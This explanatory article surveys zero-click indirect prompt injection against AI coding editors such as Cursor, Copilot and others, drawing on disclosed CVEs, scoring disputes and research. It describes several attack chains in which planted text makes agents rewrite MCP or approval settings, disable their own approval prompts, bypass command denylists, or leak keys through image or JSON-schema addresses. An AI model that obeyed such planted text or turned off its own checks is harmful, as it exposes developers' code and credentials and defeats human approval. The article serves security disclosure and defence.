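# Zero-click prompt injection in AI coding editors and the security of agent-based development tools

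## How AI coding editors work, and what "zero-click" means

An AI coding editor is a program for writing software (an integrated development environment, or IDE) with a coding agent built in or added. The agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands in a loop until it has finished a programming task. Cursor and GitHub Copilot are two widely used examples, and Anthropic's Claude Code does the same work from a terminal. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on these tools, cites figures of 15 million developers for Copilot by early 2025 and more than a million users for Cursor in under two years.

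A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and some of that text may contain instructions. If the model follows such an instruction as if it came from the user, security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Depending on what the agent can do, the consequences include remote code execution, where an outsider runs any commands they choose on the victim's machine, and exfiltration, where private data is sent to an attacker. An attack is zero-click if it needs no click or approval from the victim beyond ordinary use of the tool. Adversa AI, a security company, says firms including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Cursor and Perplexity have shipped products vulnerable to zero-click attacks.

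### One cycle of a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI built the cycle for Codex, its coding agent. Other products differ in detail, but all use the same loop.

When the developer types a request, the program around the model, which engineers call the harness, puts it into a longer text called the prompt. In Codex, the prompt begins with a system message, a list of the available tools and the vendor's instructions for the model. It then describes what the agent may do without asking, includes any standing instructions from the user, names the current folder, and ends with the request. Everything the model receives this way is its context.

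The model then returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "write this file" or "run this command". The model cannot access the disk or the network itself, so the harness carries out the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In Bolin's example, the developer wants a diagram added to the project's README file, its introductory document. The model first requests a command that displays the file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's text to the next prompt, which gives the model what it needs to propose an edit. The loop can run through hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a message without one, which ends the turn and returns control to the developer.

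Each new prompt in Codex contains the entire previous prompt, with the latest items added at the end, and the history carries over when the developer sends another message. A sentence that the agent read at its third tool call is still in the prompt at its fortieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space. Planted text can therefore take effect later than the step at which the agent reads it.

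Some tools come with the product, such as the one that runs terminal commands. Users can add others through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to outside programs and services. An MCP server is a program that gives the agent tools, for example to list the issues in a bug tracker or read a chat channel. These added tools expand what the agent can reach, and the product's own protections may not cover them. Codex runs its terminal tool in a sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own guardrails.

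### One stream of text

Codex labels each message in the prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), which indicates how much weight the model should give to the content. The label and the content are part of the same sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. The model learns in training to respect the roles, but no mechanism forces it to.

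Database programmers have solved a similar problem. Many websites store their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a site builds a command by pasting in a visitor's search term, the visitor can type something that the database will read as a further command. This is called SQL injection. Programmers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which they send the command with a placeholder and supply the search term separately. The database parses the command before it processes the term, so it treats whatever the visitor types as data.

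Language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. There is "only ever 'next token'", meaning that the model predicts what text is likely to follow from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions, or mark certain passages as data. Both measures help, but he regards them as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and he advises organisations to plan for the risk that remains.

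The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and covers two kinds of attack. In direct prompt injection, the user types the rogue instruction, usually to make a chatbot ignore the rules of the company that runs it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and puts the instruction in text that the system will later process. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. The indirect form matters far more for coding agents because the user is the victim.

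### What outsiders can write, and what the agent is allowed to do

Text from strangers reaches a coding agent by several routes:

- Repository files. Developers routinely copy public projects and libraries, and the agent reads their source code, comments and documentation.
- Rule files. These tell the agent how to behave in a given project, for instance which naming conventions to follow. Liu and colleagues took theirs from a public collection with over 33,000 stars (bookmarks by users) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.
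- Web pages and search results that the agent fetches while it works.
- Issues, tickets and chat messages that arrive through MCP. On a public project anyone with an account can usually open an issue.

Rule files deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because their purpose is to instruct the model. Codex puts a developer's standing instructions into the prompt under the role "user", the same role as the developer's own request. A developer who downloads someone else's rules is therefore giving a stranger's text that role, and Liu and colleagues point out that few people check large imported files line by line.

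The agent usually runs as part of the editor, which has the developer's own permissions. Unless something restricts it, the agent can read the source code of every project on the machine, read the keys and passwords stored there, and run commands in the terminal. For many developers, those keys give access to a company's cloud servers or let them publish software that other people install.

Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone without the program's authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The textbook case is a compiler with permission to write to a computer's billing records. A user who isn't allowed to change the records names them as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites them. David C argues that this is a better model for prompt injection than code injection is, except that engineers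 can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas language models are, in his words, "inherently confusable". He advises judging a system by the worst that could happen if the attacker controlled its tools directly.

Liu and colleagues formally define the attack. A developer gives the editor an instruction *I* for some task, with a codebase *C* and external resources *R*, such as rule files or MCP servers. The attacker places a payload in *R*, and the attack succeeds if the editor executes an unauthorised terminal command while completing the task. The attacker controls only *R* and has no access to the developer's machine. The definition is convenient for testing because testers only need to check whether the command ran. However, it leaves out some harms, because an agent can rewrite a settings file or send data to a web address without using the terminal.

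### A harmless example, step by step

Suppose a developer maintains a public project and has connected its issue tracker to the editor through MCP. The developer asks the agent to summarize the open issues. One of them reports a real bug in how the program displays dates, but ends with a sentence telling AI assistants to create an empty file called "hello" in the project.

1. The editor assembles the prompt, including a list of tools. A summary requires no writing. If the editor offered only tools for reading, the sentence in the seventh issue could accomplish nothing.
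2. The model returns a tool call to fetch the issues, and the editor carries it out. This is what the developer wanted. The connection could be set to fetch only issues by members of the project, at the price of an incomplete summary.
3. The editor appends all twelve issues to the prompt. At this point a filter can search for text that resembles an instruction, or the editor can mark the issues as data. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. He warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways.
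4. The model produces its next output. Its training may lead it to mention the odd sentence in the summary and do nothing more. It may also return a tool call to create the file. The same text can fail on one attempt and work on the next.
5. The editor receives the request to create the file. Ordinary program code now decides what happens. It can refuse by a fixed rule, or show an approval prompt, a dialog that asks the developer to allow one action. Somebody who asked for a summary has good reason to be puzzled by a new file. MITRE, the US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has an entry for products that take security-critical actions without properly consulting a human.
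6. The computer creates the file. Had the agent used a terminal command for this, a sandbox would have let it through, because the agent is supposed to be able to write inside the workspace, the project folder that the editor has open. The sandbox would have blocked the same command if it had been aimed at the developer's personal settings elsewhere on the disk.
7. The editor reports success to the model, and the model writes the summary, which may or may not mention the file. The developer can still find it in the list of changed files. David C recommends logging tool calls, failed ones included, because attackers probably need several tries to get an injection right.

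If the file contained a malicious instruction, such as one to send a password to an outside address, that instruction would go through the same steps.

The measures at steps 3 and 4 make an attack less likely to succeed. Those at steps 1 and 6, and a fixed rule at step 5, work regardless of what the model outputs, provided the programmers have left no gaps in them. For this reason, David C emphasizes "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards". He also likes a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: once a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the agent in the example would have had a stranger's privileges from step 3 onwards and could not have written to the project. The rule is attractive, but it would get in the way of most programming jobs, which involve other people's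 code or documentation and also require the agent to write files and run them.

### Zero-click, one-click and code that runs on opening

If the editor shows no approval prompt at step 5, the developer has only typed one reasonable request. In coding tools, "zero-click" describes this situation. The agent reads the attacker's text during ordinary work, and the harmful action follows without the victim clicking on anything the attacker sent or approving anything harmful. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), which describes two flaws that Cursor fixed in version 3.0, uses the term this way for attacks in which the victim enters an innocuous prompt and the agent picks up the planted text from an MCP server or a web search.

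"Zero-click" has a looser meaning for AI coding editors than in mobile-phone security, where it normally means that a message can take over a phone without its owner doing anything. A coding agent reads nothing until someone uses it, unless it is one that starts automatically, for example when someone opens an issue. The stricter meaning applies to those agents too.

In a one-click attack, the victim approves something that looks safe. In *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)*, the security researcher danusminimus describes a flaw that allowed both one-click and zero-click attacks. He reported it in August 2025, and Cursor fixed it in January 2026. In the one-click version, the agent first changed some settings that common developer tools rely on, without asking. The developer then approved a familiar command, and the changed settings made it run the attacker's code. This shows the limits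 of an approval prompt, since the developer could see the command but not the changed settings. The zero-click version required no approval at any stage.

Some attacks do not involve the AI model. A project folder can contain configuration that makes the editor start a program as soon as someone opens the folder. The usual protection is a trust prompt, a dialog where the developer chooses whether to trust the whole project. Such an attack may need only one click, or none if the dialog is missing, but it is not prompt injection, and a model that resisted every planted instruction would not prevent it.

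Automatic approval makes it harder to decide whether an attack is zero-click. Many developers let the agent run commands without asking, and Liu and colleagues assume this setting throughout their study because they consider it common practice. An attack on such a machine requires no click when it happens, but the developer chose earlier, perhaps months before, to give up the chance to object. Whether that choice counts as the victim's participation depends partly on the scoring rules.

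### How the public records treat the victim's part

Publicly known software flaws receive a number under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) scheme. An authorised organisation, often the vendor or a platform such as GitHub, reserves the number and later publishes a record with a description, the affected versions and usually a severity score. OpenCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) reproduces a typical record, for CVE-2025-54135. GitHub reserved the number on 16 July 2025, and by 5 August the record listed the flaw as fixed in Cursor version 1.3.9.

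The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which belongs to the non-profit FIRST. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do in a reasonable worst case. A formula then turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. A short code called the vector string records the answers so others can see where the number came from. FIRST notes that the organisation maintaining the product usually produces the score or has a third party do it.

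One of the questions concerns user interaction. In version 3.1 of the system, the answer is "None" if an attacker can exploit the flaw without any user taking part, and "Required" if a user must "take some action" first. The answers for three flaws in coding editors show little agreement on what this means.

| Flaw | Scored by | Attack vector | User interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot and Visual Studio, CVE-2025-53773 | Microsoft | Local | Required | 7.8 (version 3.1) |
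| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | GitHub | Network | None | 8.6 (version 3.1) |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | NVD | Network | None | 9.8 (version 3.1) |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50548 | GitHub | Network | None | 9.3 (version 4.0) |

The first two flaws, both published in August 2025, are similar. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*, planted text could make Copilot change a settings file in the project without the user's approval, which could then let the attacker's code run. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* links to Microsoft's advisory and patch. *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a similar attack on Cursor, also "without user approval". Yet Microsoft rated user interaction as "Required" for the Copilot flaw, while GitHub rated it as "None" for the Cursor flaw. NVD's own analysts also chose "None", as cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-54135* shows, but they disagreed with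 GitHub on other parts of the rating and gave the flaw a severity score of 9.8.

Microsoft's vector and NVD's differ only on whether the attack comes over the network and whether a user takes part. Under the version 3.1 formula, removing user involvement from Microsoft's vector would raise its score from 7.8 to 8.4. For a network attack that is otherwise scored the same way, that change raises the score from 8.8 to 9.8 and the rating from "high" to "critical", a label that many companies use to decide what to repair first.

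Both "Required" and "None" are defensible. The developer has to open the project and type a request before the attack can work, which counts in favor of "Required". But those actions have nothing to do with the attacker, and the score should assume that someone is using the editor. FIRST also tells analysts to assume whatever configuration the attack requires, so under version 3.1 a developer's earlier decision to turn on automatic approval does not by itself change "None" to "Required".

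Version 4.0 of CVSS splits the "Required" value for user interaction into "Passive" and "Active". CERT/CC's *User Interaction* defines "Passive" as limited, involuntary interaction in which the user subverts no protection, and "Active" as specific, conscious interaction with the attacker's payload or the subverting of a protection. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* gives a routine login as an example of passive interaction. By that standard, an ordinary request to a coding agent looks passive. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), the record of one of the DuneSlide flaws, lists user interaction as "None", but its phrase "no user interaction beyond a benign prompt" seems to fit "Passive" better.

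Such differences also occur outside AI. For an unrelated flaw, NVD analysts changed a submitted answer from "None" to "Required" because they saw that the victim had to browse or click. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 03/12/2025* (2025) includes a change in the opposite direction. A "None" or "Required" in a CVE record is therefore weak evidence of whether an attack is zero-click, and the description of what the victim has to do is a better guide.

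A vendor can also dispute that a report describes a flaw by pointing to its threat model, which states the attackers and situations the product should withstand. According to Adversa AI, Microsoft in 2024 compared attacks of this class to things an intruder might do after breaking in, and issued no CVE number. Ten months later, a flaw in the same product received one, with a score of 9.3. Cursor at first rejected the DuneSlide reports because its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, but reopened them after Ravia's team took the matter to Cursor's security staff.

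## 2023 to August 2025: from suggesting code to editing their own settings

The first AI coding assistants completed code. The version of GitHub Copilot that researchers could test in early 2023 collected snippets from the files a developer had recently opened and suggested the next line or function. The suggestion did nothing until the developer accepted it. An instruction planted in a library's comments would probably have produced a strange suggestion, and developers were supposed to read suggestions anyway. It was reasonable to treat prompt injection in such a tool as a nuisance as long as the assistant had no other way to act.

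### The first tests

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first academic account of indirect prompt injection. Until then, most people had assumed that anyone attacking a language model would be the one typing to it.

The researchers built a mock assistant from OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, reading and sending email, and storing notes. In one test, the compromised assistant fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server. In another, it saved part of the injection to its notes and fell under the attacker's control again when it read them in a later session. The researchers also steered Bing Chat, a real product, with text hidden in a web page. These demonstrations, which used prepared content and 2023 models, show that the attack was possible but give no success rate.

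Their test on Copilot was less successful. They put the injection in a comment in a software package. When a developer opened the package, the comment could enter the model's context and influence later suggestions. The attack worked in small examples but lost much of its effect in larger applications. Copilot's method for choosing snippets was a trade secret, so they could not tell how well the attack would work in practice. They also conceded that anyone who imports a hostile package has already let its author run code. The injection only made the attack stealthier, since only a human reading the code could find it.

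Greshake and colleagues' warning about autonomy turned out to matter more than their Copilot result. They called language models "vulnerable gatekeepers to systems infrastructure" and expected the risk to grow as systems acted with less oversight.

### Leaks through the chat window

Coding assistants then gained chat panels, where developers could ask questions about a project. These panels displayed formatted answers, including images. To display an image, a program requests it from a web address, and that address can carry data to whoever runs the server.

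Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* describes a data leak from June 2024. Text planted in a project could make the model include an image in its answer whose address contained private code. The request for the image went out as soon as the answer appeared on the screen, so even a careful reader had no chance to judge the answer before the code leaked. GitHub fixed the flaw by disabling images from untrusted domains. Willison listed ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier cases of the same flaw.

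A year later, EchoLeak made "zero-click" a common term for attacks on AI assistants. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant separate from GitHub Copilot. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the attacker only had to send the victim an email. When the victim later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot searched the mailbox and company files for relevant material and could retrieve the attacker's email. The email contained instructions for the model to put the most sensitive information it could see in an image's address.

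Microsoft defended against this with a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove external links, and a rule that let the browser load images only from approved sites. Ravia's team at Aim Labs worded the email as if it were addressed to a human, found link formats that the filter missed, and sent the data through a Microsoft service on the approved list. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also reports no exploitation in the wild.

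Ravia called EchoLeak the first known zero-click AI vulnerability, while Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products. Both descriptions are fair. The method of extracting data was already known, but in earlier cases the user had typically pointed the chatbot at the malicious source, whereas here the assistant fetched it during an unrelated task. The term "zero-click" was later applied to coding tools in the same sense.

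### What agent mode changed

EchoLeak could only disclose information, but by the summer of 2025 coding assistants could do much more. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes the new agent mode of Copilot's chat extension for VS Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor. The agent could use built-in tools and MCP servers to write code and work with outside systems. GitHub warned that a prompt injection in the conversation could expose access tokens and confidential files, or run arbitrary code without the user's explicit consent.

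In the 2023 Copilot test, the attacker needed the developer to open a particular package. MCP connections removed that requirement.

Developers also did not always get to review changes before they were saved. *GitHub Copilot*, a report on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how Copilot's agent could create and change files in the workspace without approval. The agent saved its changes to disk immediately, while many other editors first showed the developer a comparison of the old and new text.

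An agent that can edit freely inside the workspace can change source code and also the files that the editor reads for its own instructions. There is a reasonable case for allowing free edits to source code. A large task may touch dozens of files, and approving each edit would be tedious. Source code also does nothing until someone runs it, and most projects keep a history from which the developer can restore an earlier version.

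### CurXecute: a new file that the editor obeyed

Cursor keeps its list of MCP servers in a settings file. An entry can name a program on the developer's computer, and Cursor starts that program so the agent can use its tools. Anyone who can add an entry can therefore choose a program for Cursor to start.

After EchoLeak, Aim Labs looked for the same weakness in tools that run on a developer's own machine. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, describes what the company found in Cursor and named CurXecute, now CVE-2025-54135. His example uses Slack, a workplace chat service:

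1. The developer connects Cursor to Slack through an ordinary MCP server.
2. The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, with instructions meant for an agent.
3. The developer asks the agent to summarise recent messages. Cursor fetches them, and the attacker's text enters the prompt.
4. The model follows the planted instructions and returns a tool call that adds an entry to the MCP settings file.
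5. Cursor writes the entry to disk and immediately starts the program that the entry names, with the developer's permissions.

In Abu's demonstration, the developer made one harmless request and did not approve anything, yet the program ran. It only created an empty file, but a real attacker could have used the same vulnerability to steal data or install ransomware.

According to the official record, reproduced in GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, the flaw came from a gap in Cursor's approval rules. Cursor let the agent write ordinary workspace files freely but required the developer's approval to edit existing dotfiles, which are files whose names begin with a dot and which often hold settings. Creating a new dotfile did not require approval. If a project had no MCP settings file, the agent could therefore create one without asking the developer.

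The rule makes sense for preventing an agent from damaging settings the developer has already made. But it doesn't protect against an attacker when the settings file is missing, because creating the file gives the attacker the same power as editing it.

Abu's account differs from the record in some details. He describes the settings file in the developer's home folder, which applies to every project, and says that a suggested edit reached the disk before the developer could accept or reject it, so clicking "reject" was too late. Aim Security told The Hacker News, a security news site, that the core cause was that Cursor started new entries automatically, while the official record emphasises the missing approval for new files. The attack needed both behaviours. If Cursor had required approval before writing the file, the developer could have stopped the attack at step 4. Even with the malicious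 entry on disk, the attack would have failed at step 5 if starting an unfamiliar program had required approval.

### Which score, and which version

Published reports give CurXecute a severity score of 8.5, 8.6 or 9.8. GitHub rated it as a network attack of high complexity that requires low privileges and no user interaction, and whose damage extends beyond the vulnerable program. GitHub's record lists a score of 8.6 for these ratings. NVD lists the same ratings with a score of 8.5, which Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* also uses. The CVSS version 3.1 formula gives a little over 8.45 for these ratings, which the rules round up to 8.5, so the 8.6 appears to be a mistake.

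The 9.8 comes from NVD's analysts, who chose low complexity, no privileges and damage confined to the vulnerable program. Neither their answers nor GitHub's are clearly wrong. High complexity is plausible because a model may ignore the planted text and the attacker has to wait for a suitable request. However, FIRST's rule about configuration means analysts should assume the service is already connected. "Low privileges" suits the Slack example, where the attacker needs an account, but a web page found through a search engine requires no account with the victim's company. If GitHub had changed only its privileges answer to "None", its score would have risen from 8.5 to 9.0, the bottom of the "critical" range.

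Sources also disagree about which version fixed the flaw. Aim Labs reported it on 7 July 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day for release in version 1.3, which came out on 29 July. Abu therefore gives 1.3 as the fixed version. SC Media noted that Cursor's advisory had not yet appeared when he published on 1 August. The official record, published on 5 August, lists every version below 1.3.9 as vulnerable. AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)*, which cites Cursor's advisory, gives 1.2.1 as the last affected version and 1.3.9 as the patched one, which leaves the status of the releases in between unclear.

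The public records do not show whether Cursor fixed the flaw in 1.3 and named a later release in its advisory, or needed further changes after 1.3 to complete the fix. Version 1.3.9 is the safe answer because every account is consistent with it containing the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation as of 5 August.

### MCPoison: approval for a name

Version 1.3 also fixed a second flaw in how Cursor handled MCP settings, CVE-2025-54136. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, call it MCPoison in *CVE-2025-54136*. They examined what happened when a project's settings changed after a developer had approved them.

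When a developer opened a project with an unfamiliar MCP entry, Cursor showed an approval prompt. Once the developer approved the entry, Cursor recorded the approval by name and did not check whether the entry's command later changed. An attacker who could edit a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. The new command ran without a prompt after the colleague downloaded the change, and again each time they opened the project.

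This attack needs no language model. According to Cursor's own advisory, the attacker does need write access to a project that the victim uses, or some other way to change files on the victim's machine. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives MCPoison a severity score of 7.2, lower than any of the scores for CurXecute. The attack also requires one click at the start, because the victim has to approve the original entry. That approval was reasonable because the command was harmless at the time, but Cursor treated it as permission for whatever the attacker put there later.

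Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July. Cursor's release notes for 1.3 did not specifically mention it, so the researchers tested the new version themselves. They found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a new approval prompt. The fix ties approval to the entry's content, so Cursor also asks users about some changes that make no difference.

### An agent that turned off its own approval prompts

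The Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773 resembles CurXecute, but the agent could remove the need for approval altogether instead of having to name a program in the settings file.

VS Code had an experimental setting that made Copilot carry out every tool call without asking. Users call this "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). The setting was in the normal version of the editor, and a project's own settings file could turn it on. Rehberger realised that Copilot could write to this file.

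In his demonstration, Rehberger planted the instructions in a source file because that was the easiest way to test them. When the developer asked Copilot about the file, Copilot first changed the setting, creating the settings file if the project lacked one. The change took effect at once, so Copilot could then run a terminal command without an approval prompt. Rehberger used this to open the computer's calculator, a traditional, harmless way to show that an attack works. He reproduced the attack on Windows and macOS.

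Visible instructions were enough to establish the flaw, but he also tried writing them in invisible characters, which a developer reviewing the file would not see. This worked several times but was unreliable. Models often refused the instructions, and VS Code usually displayed a warning about the characters.

Rehberger reported the problem on 29 June. Microsoft replied some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and it released a fix with its August security updates. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, had found the flaw independently. Microsoft's record, as reproduced by GCVE, lists Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 as the fixed version. Rehberger had demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a separate program, but he considered the flaw fixed after the August update. The record does not include details of how the fix works.

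| | CurXecute | MCPoison | Copilot settings flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2025-54135 | CVE-2025-54136 | CVE-2025-53773 |
| What the attacker needs | Text that the agent will read | Write access to a shared project or the victim's files | Text that the agent will read |
| What changes | A new entry in the MCP settings | The command in an approved MCP entry | The setting that controls approval prompts |
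| Why no prompt appears | Creating the file needs no approval | Cursor checks only the entry's name | Editing the settings needs no approval |
| Repaired version | Cursor 1.3.9, possibly 1.3 | Cursor 1.3 | Visual Studio 2022 17.14.12 |

### Why a settings file can be as dangerous as a program

In these three cases, text in a settings file could cause commands to run because of how the editor used the file. Cursor started the program named in an MCP entry. Copilot's approval setting named no program, but changing it let the agent run any command. An agent that is allowed to edit such files without approval can therefore also run commands without approval, whatever its approval rules for the terminal.

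Rehberger found other ways to exploit the same weakness. The agent could write to a file of tasks that VS Code can run, or add a malicious MCP server. If a developer used two agents, one could change the list of commands that the other was allowed to run. He recommended that a human approve file changes before the agent makes them. That would cover every such file, including those nobody has thought of, but it would also make agents much less convenient.

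The alternative is to protect only the files that control the editor. This requires the vendor to know every such file and recognise it reliably. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes a flaw that Cursor fixed in version 1.7, in which its check for sensitive files was case-sensitive although some file systems are not. Later in 2025, researchers also found attacks that used ordinary settings of the underlying editor.

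### The disclosures of August 2025

Many similar reports appeared in the same weeks. Rehberger published one a day in August under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (Embrace The Red, 2025) announced the series, which was mainly about coding agents and intended to raise awareness of the problem. By the middle of the month, the series had covered Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Amp, Devin and OpenHands, among others (Willison, *The Summer of Johann*, 2025).

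*Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper about the project, counts more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. They included zero-click exfiltration, remote code execution and, in some products, planted instructions that persisted in the agent's long-term memory. Because one project found them all, the count doesn't measure how often attacks succeed or which product is safest. The findings do suggest that CurXecute was not a mistake peculiar to Cursor. In both Amp and Copilot, for example, an agent could change its own configuration and then run commands.

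Cursor let users write a denylist of commands that its agent could not run without approval. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* reports that researchers at Backslash found at least four ways around it. The weakness is hard to fix because the same command can be written in many ways in a shell, the program that interprets terminal commands. In version 1.3, Cursor replaced the denylist with an allowlist of the only commands the agent may run without approval.

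HiddenLayer, another security company, showed that a bypass could expose a developer's keys. Its researchers hid instructions in a project's README file and asked Cursor to download the project and help set it up. The agent searched the workspace for keys and sent them out. In a second attack, the agent used one harmless tool to read a private login key and another, which drew diagrams, to leak it. According to The Hacker News, Cursor fixed these weaknesses in version 1.3.

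Attackers could also bypass allowlists. The security company Tracebit did this in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, using a context file in a malicious project. The victim first had to allowlist a harmless command. Weaknesses in how the tool checked and displayed commands then let the attacker run others unnoticed. Google fixed this in version 0.1.14, released on 25 July.

Better models only partly solved the problem. The Stack reported in August that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin had found Claude Sonnet 4, then a recent Anthropic model, the most resistant in his tests, but that he could still trick it reliably. He hoped later models would need fewer user confirmations, but wrote that for now "we need to carefully monitor the actions performed by the model".

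## June to December 2025: ordinary editor features become a way in

By the end of August 2025, Cursor and Microsoft had repaired the flaws that let an agent rewrite its own settings. But the agents still worked inside editors with many other settings and features, most of them years older than the agents. Ari Marzouk, one of the two researchers who found the Copilot settings flaw independently of Rehberger, spent six months studying what an agent could do with those features. He published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. (Microsoft's advisories spell his name Marzuk.)

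Every product he tested was vulnerable. The Hacker News reports that he found over 30 flaws, 24 of which had CVE numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* lists ten affected products: GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie, Cline, Gemini CLI and Claude Code.

### What "100% of tested" can show

Neither The Hacker News nor Tom's Hardware explains how Marzouk chose the products or gives their exact number. The list includes many of the best-known coding tools of 2025, so he clearly didn't pick obscure products to get a dramatic result. Still, a rate from a hand-picked list can't be applied to the products he left out.

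The figure also means only that an expert found at least one working attack on each product. Like Rehberger's count, it does not measure how often attacks succeed. None of the three attacks that The Hacker News describes in detail involves Windsurf, Cline or Gemini CLI, so its readers cannot tell what was wrong with those products.

Those three attacks account for ten of the 24 CVE numbers, because each affected product usually gets its own number for the same weakness. "Over 30 flaws" therefore suggests more variety than Marzouk found. He found a few techniques that worked nearly everywhere, which is arguably worse for the vendors.

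### A chain that ends in the editor

Marzouk's attacks have three parts:

1. Planted text enters the prompt and the model follows it.
2. The agent uses tools that need no approval, typically to read and write files in the workspace.
3. A normal feature of the editor reacts to what the agent wrote, and either sends data out or runs a program.

The last step of earlier attacks usually used part of the agent itself. CurXecute added an entry to the agent's list of MCP servers, and HiddenLayer's attack on Cursor leaked a key through one of the agent's tools. In Marzouk's chain, the agent only has to write a file. The editor then completes the attack because it treats the file as if the developer had written it.

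Marzouk told The Hacker News that vendors "effectively ignore the base software (IDE) in their threat model" because its features have been there for years. Those features were reasonably safe when only people used them. A developer who changes a setting to make the editor run a program could have run that program anyway. But an agent that can write files and needs approval to run commands could change the same setting to get around the approval prompt.

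One vulnerable VS Code feature can expose many products. Cursor, Windsurf and Kiro are modified versions of the editor, while Copilot, Roo Code and Cline can run inside it as extensions. Claude Code and Gemini CLI run in a terminal, but developers often have the same folder open in an editor, which reacts to a changed file whichever program changed it. An attacker who knows how to exploit a VS Code feature only has to adapt the first two parts of the chain to each agent.

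This also means that the ten products are not ten independent tests. However, Marzouk's attacks also worked in Zed, a separate editor, and in Junie, which runs in editors made by JetBrains, a separate company, so shared code can't be the whole explanation. The makers of these editors had independently built features that trust whatever is in the project.

### A data file that makes the editor contact a server

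JSON is a common text format for structured data. A JSON file can name a schema, a second file that describes what the first may contain, and the schema can be on a website. Editors use schemas to mark mistakes and suggest field names. Tom's Hardware reported that VS Code, the JetBrains editors and Zed all fetched remote schemas automatically.

In the attack, the agent reads something private and then writes a JSON file whose schema address points to the attacker's server. The address contains the private data, so the editor sends that data to the attacker when it requests the schema. The image leak from Copilot's chat panel worked in a similar way.

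Tom's Hardware reports that the request went out even when the editor first showed the developer a preview of the change. Resilient Cyber's *Exploiting AI IDEs*, a summary of an interview with Marzouk, adds that approval controls didn't stop it either. This is probably because the editor processes the new file to display it, and fetches the schema before the developer accepts or rejects the change.

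Cursor addressed the feature itself. *CVE-2025-49150* (2025), a record republished by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the flaw to schema downloads being on by default and lists 0.51.0 as the fixed version. The record appeared on 11 June 2025, almost six months before Marzouk named the wider pattern.

The Roo Code team could not change VS Code, so it restricted its own agent. NVD's *CVE-2025-53097* describes a file-search tool that ignored the user's setting against reading outside the workspace. Version 3.20.3 made the tool follow that setting, which reduced what an attacker could steal. The update did not change schema downloads, which VS Code has on by default. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-53097* advises developers to also turn off these downloads until they have verified the update.

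JetBrains also released a fix for Junie. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58335* (2025) attributes that leak to Junie's project-search function and does not mention schemas, so the record does not show that the editor played a part.

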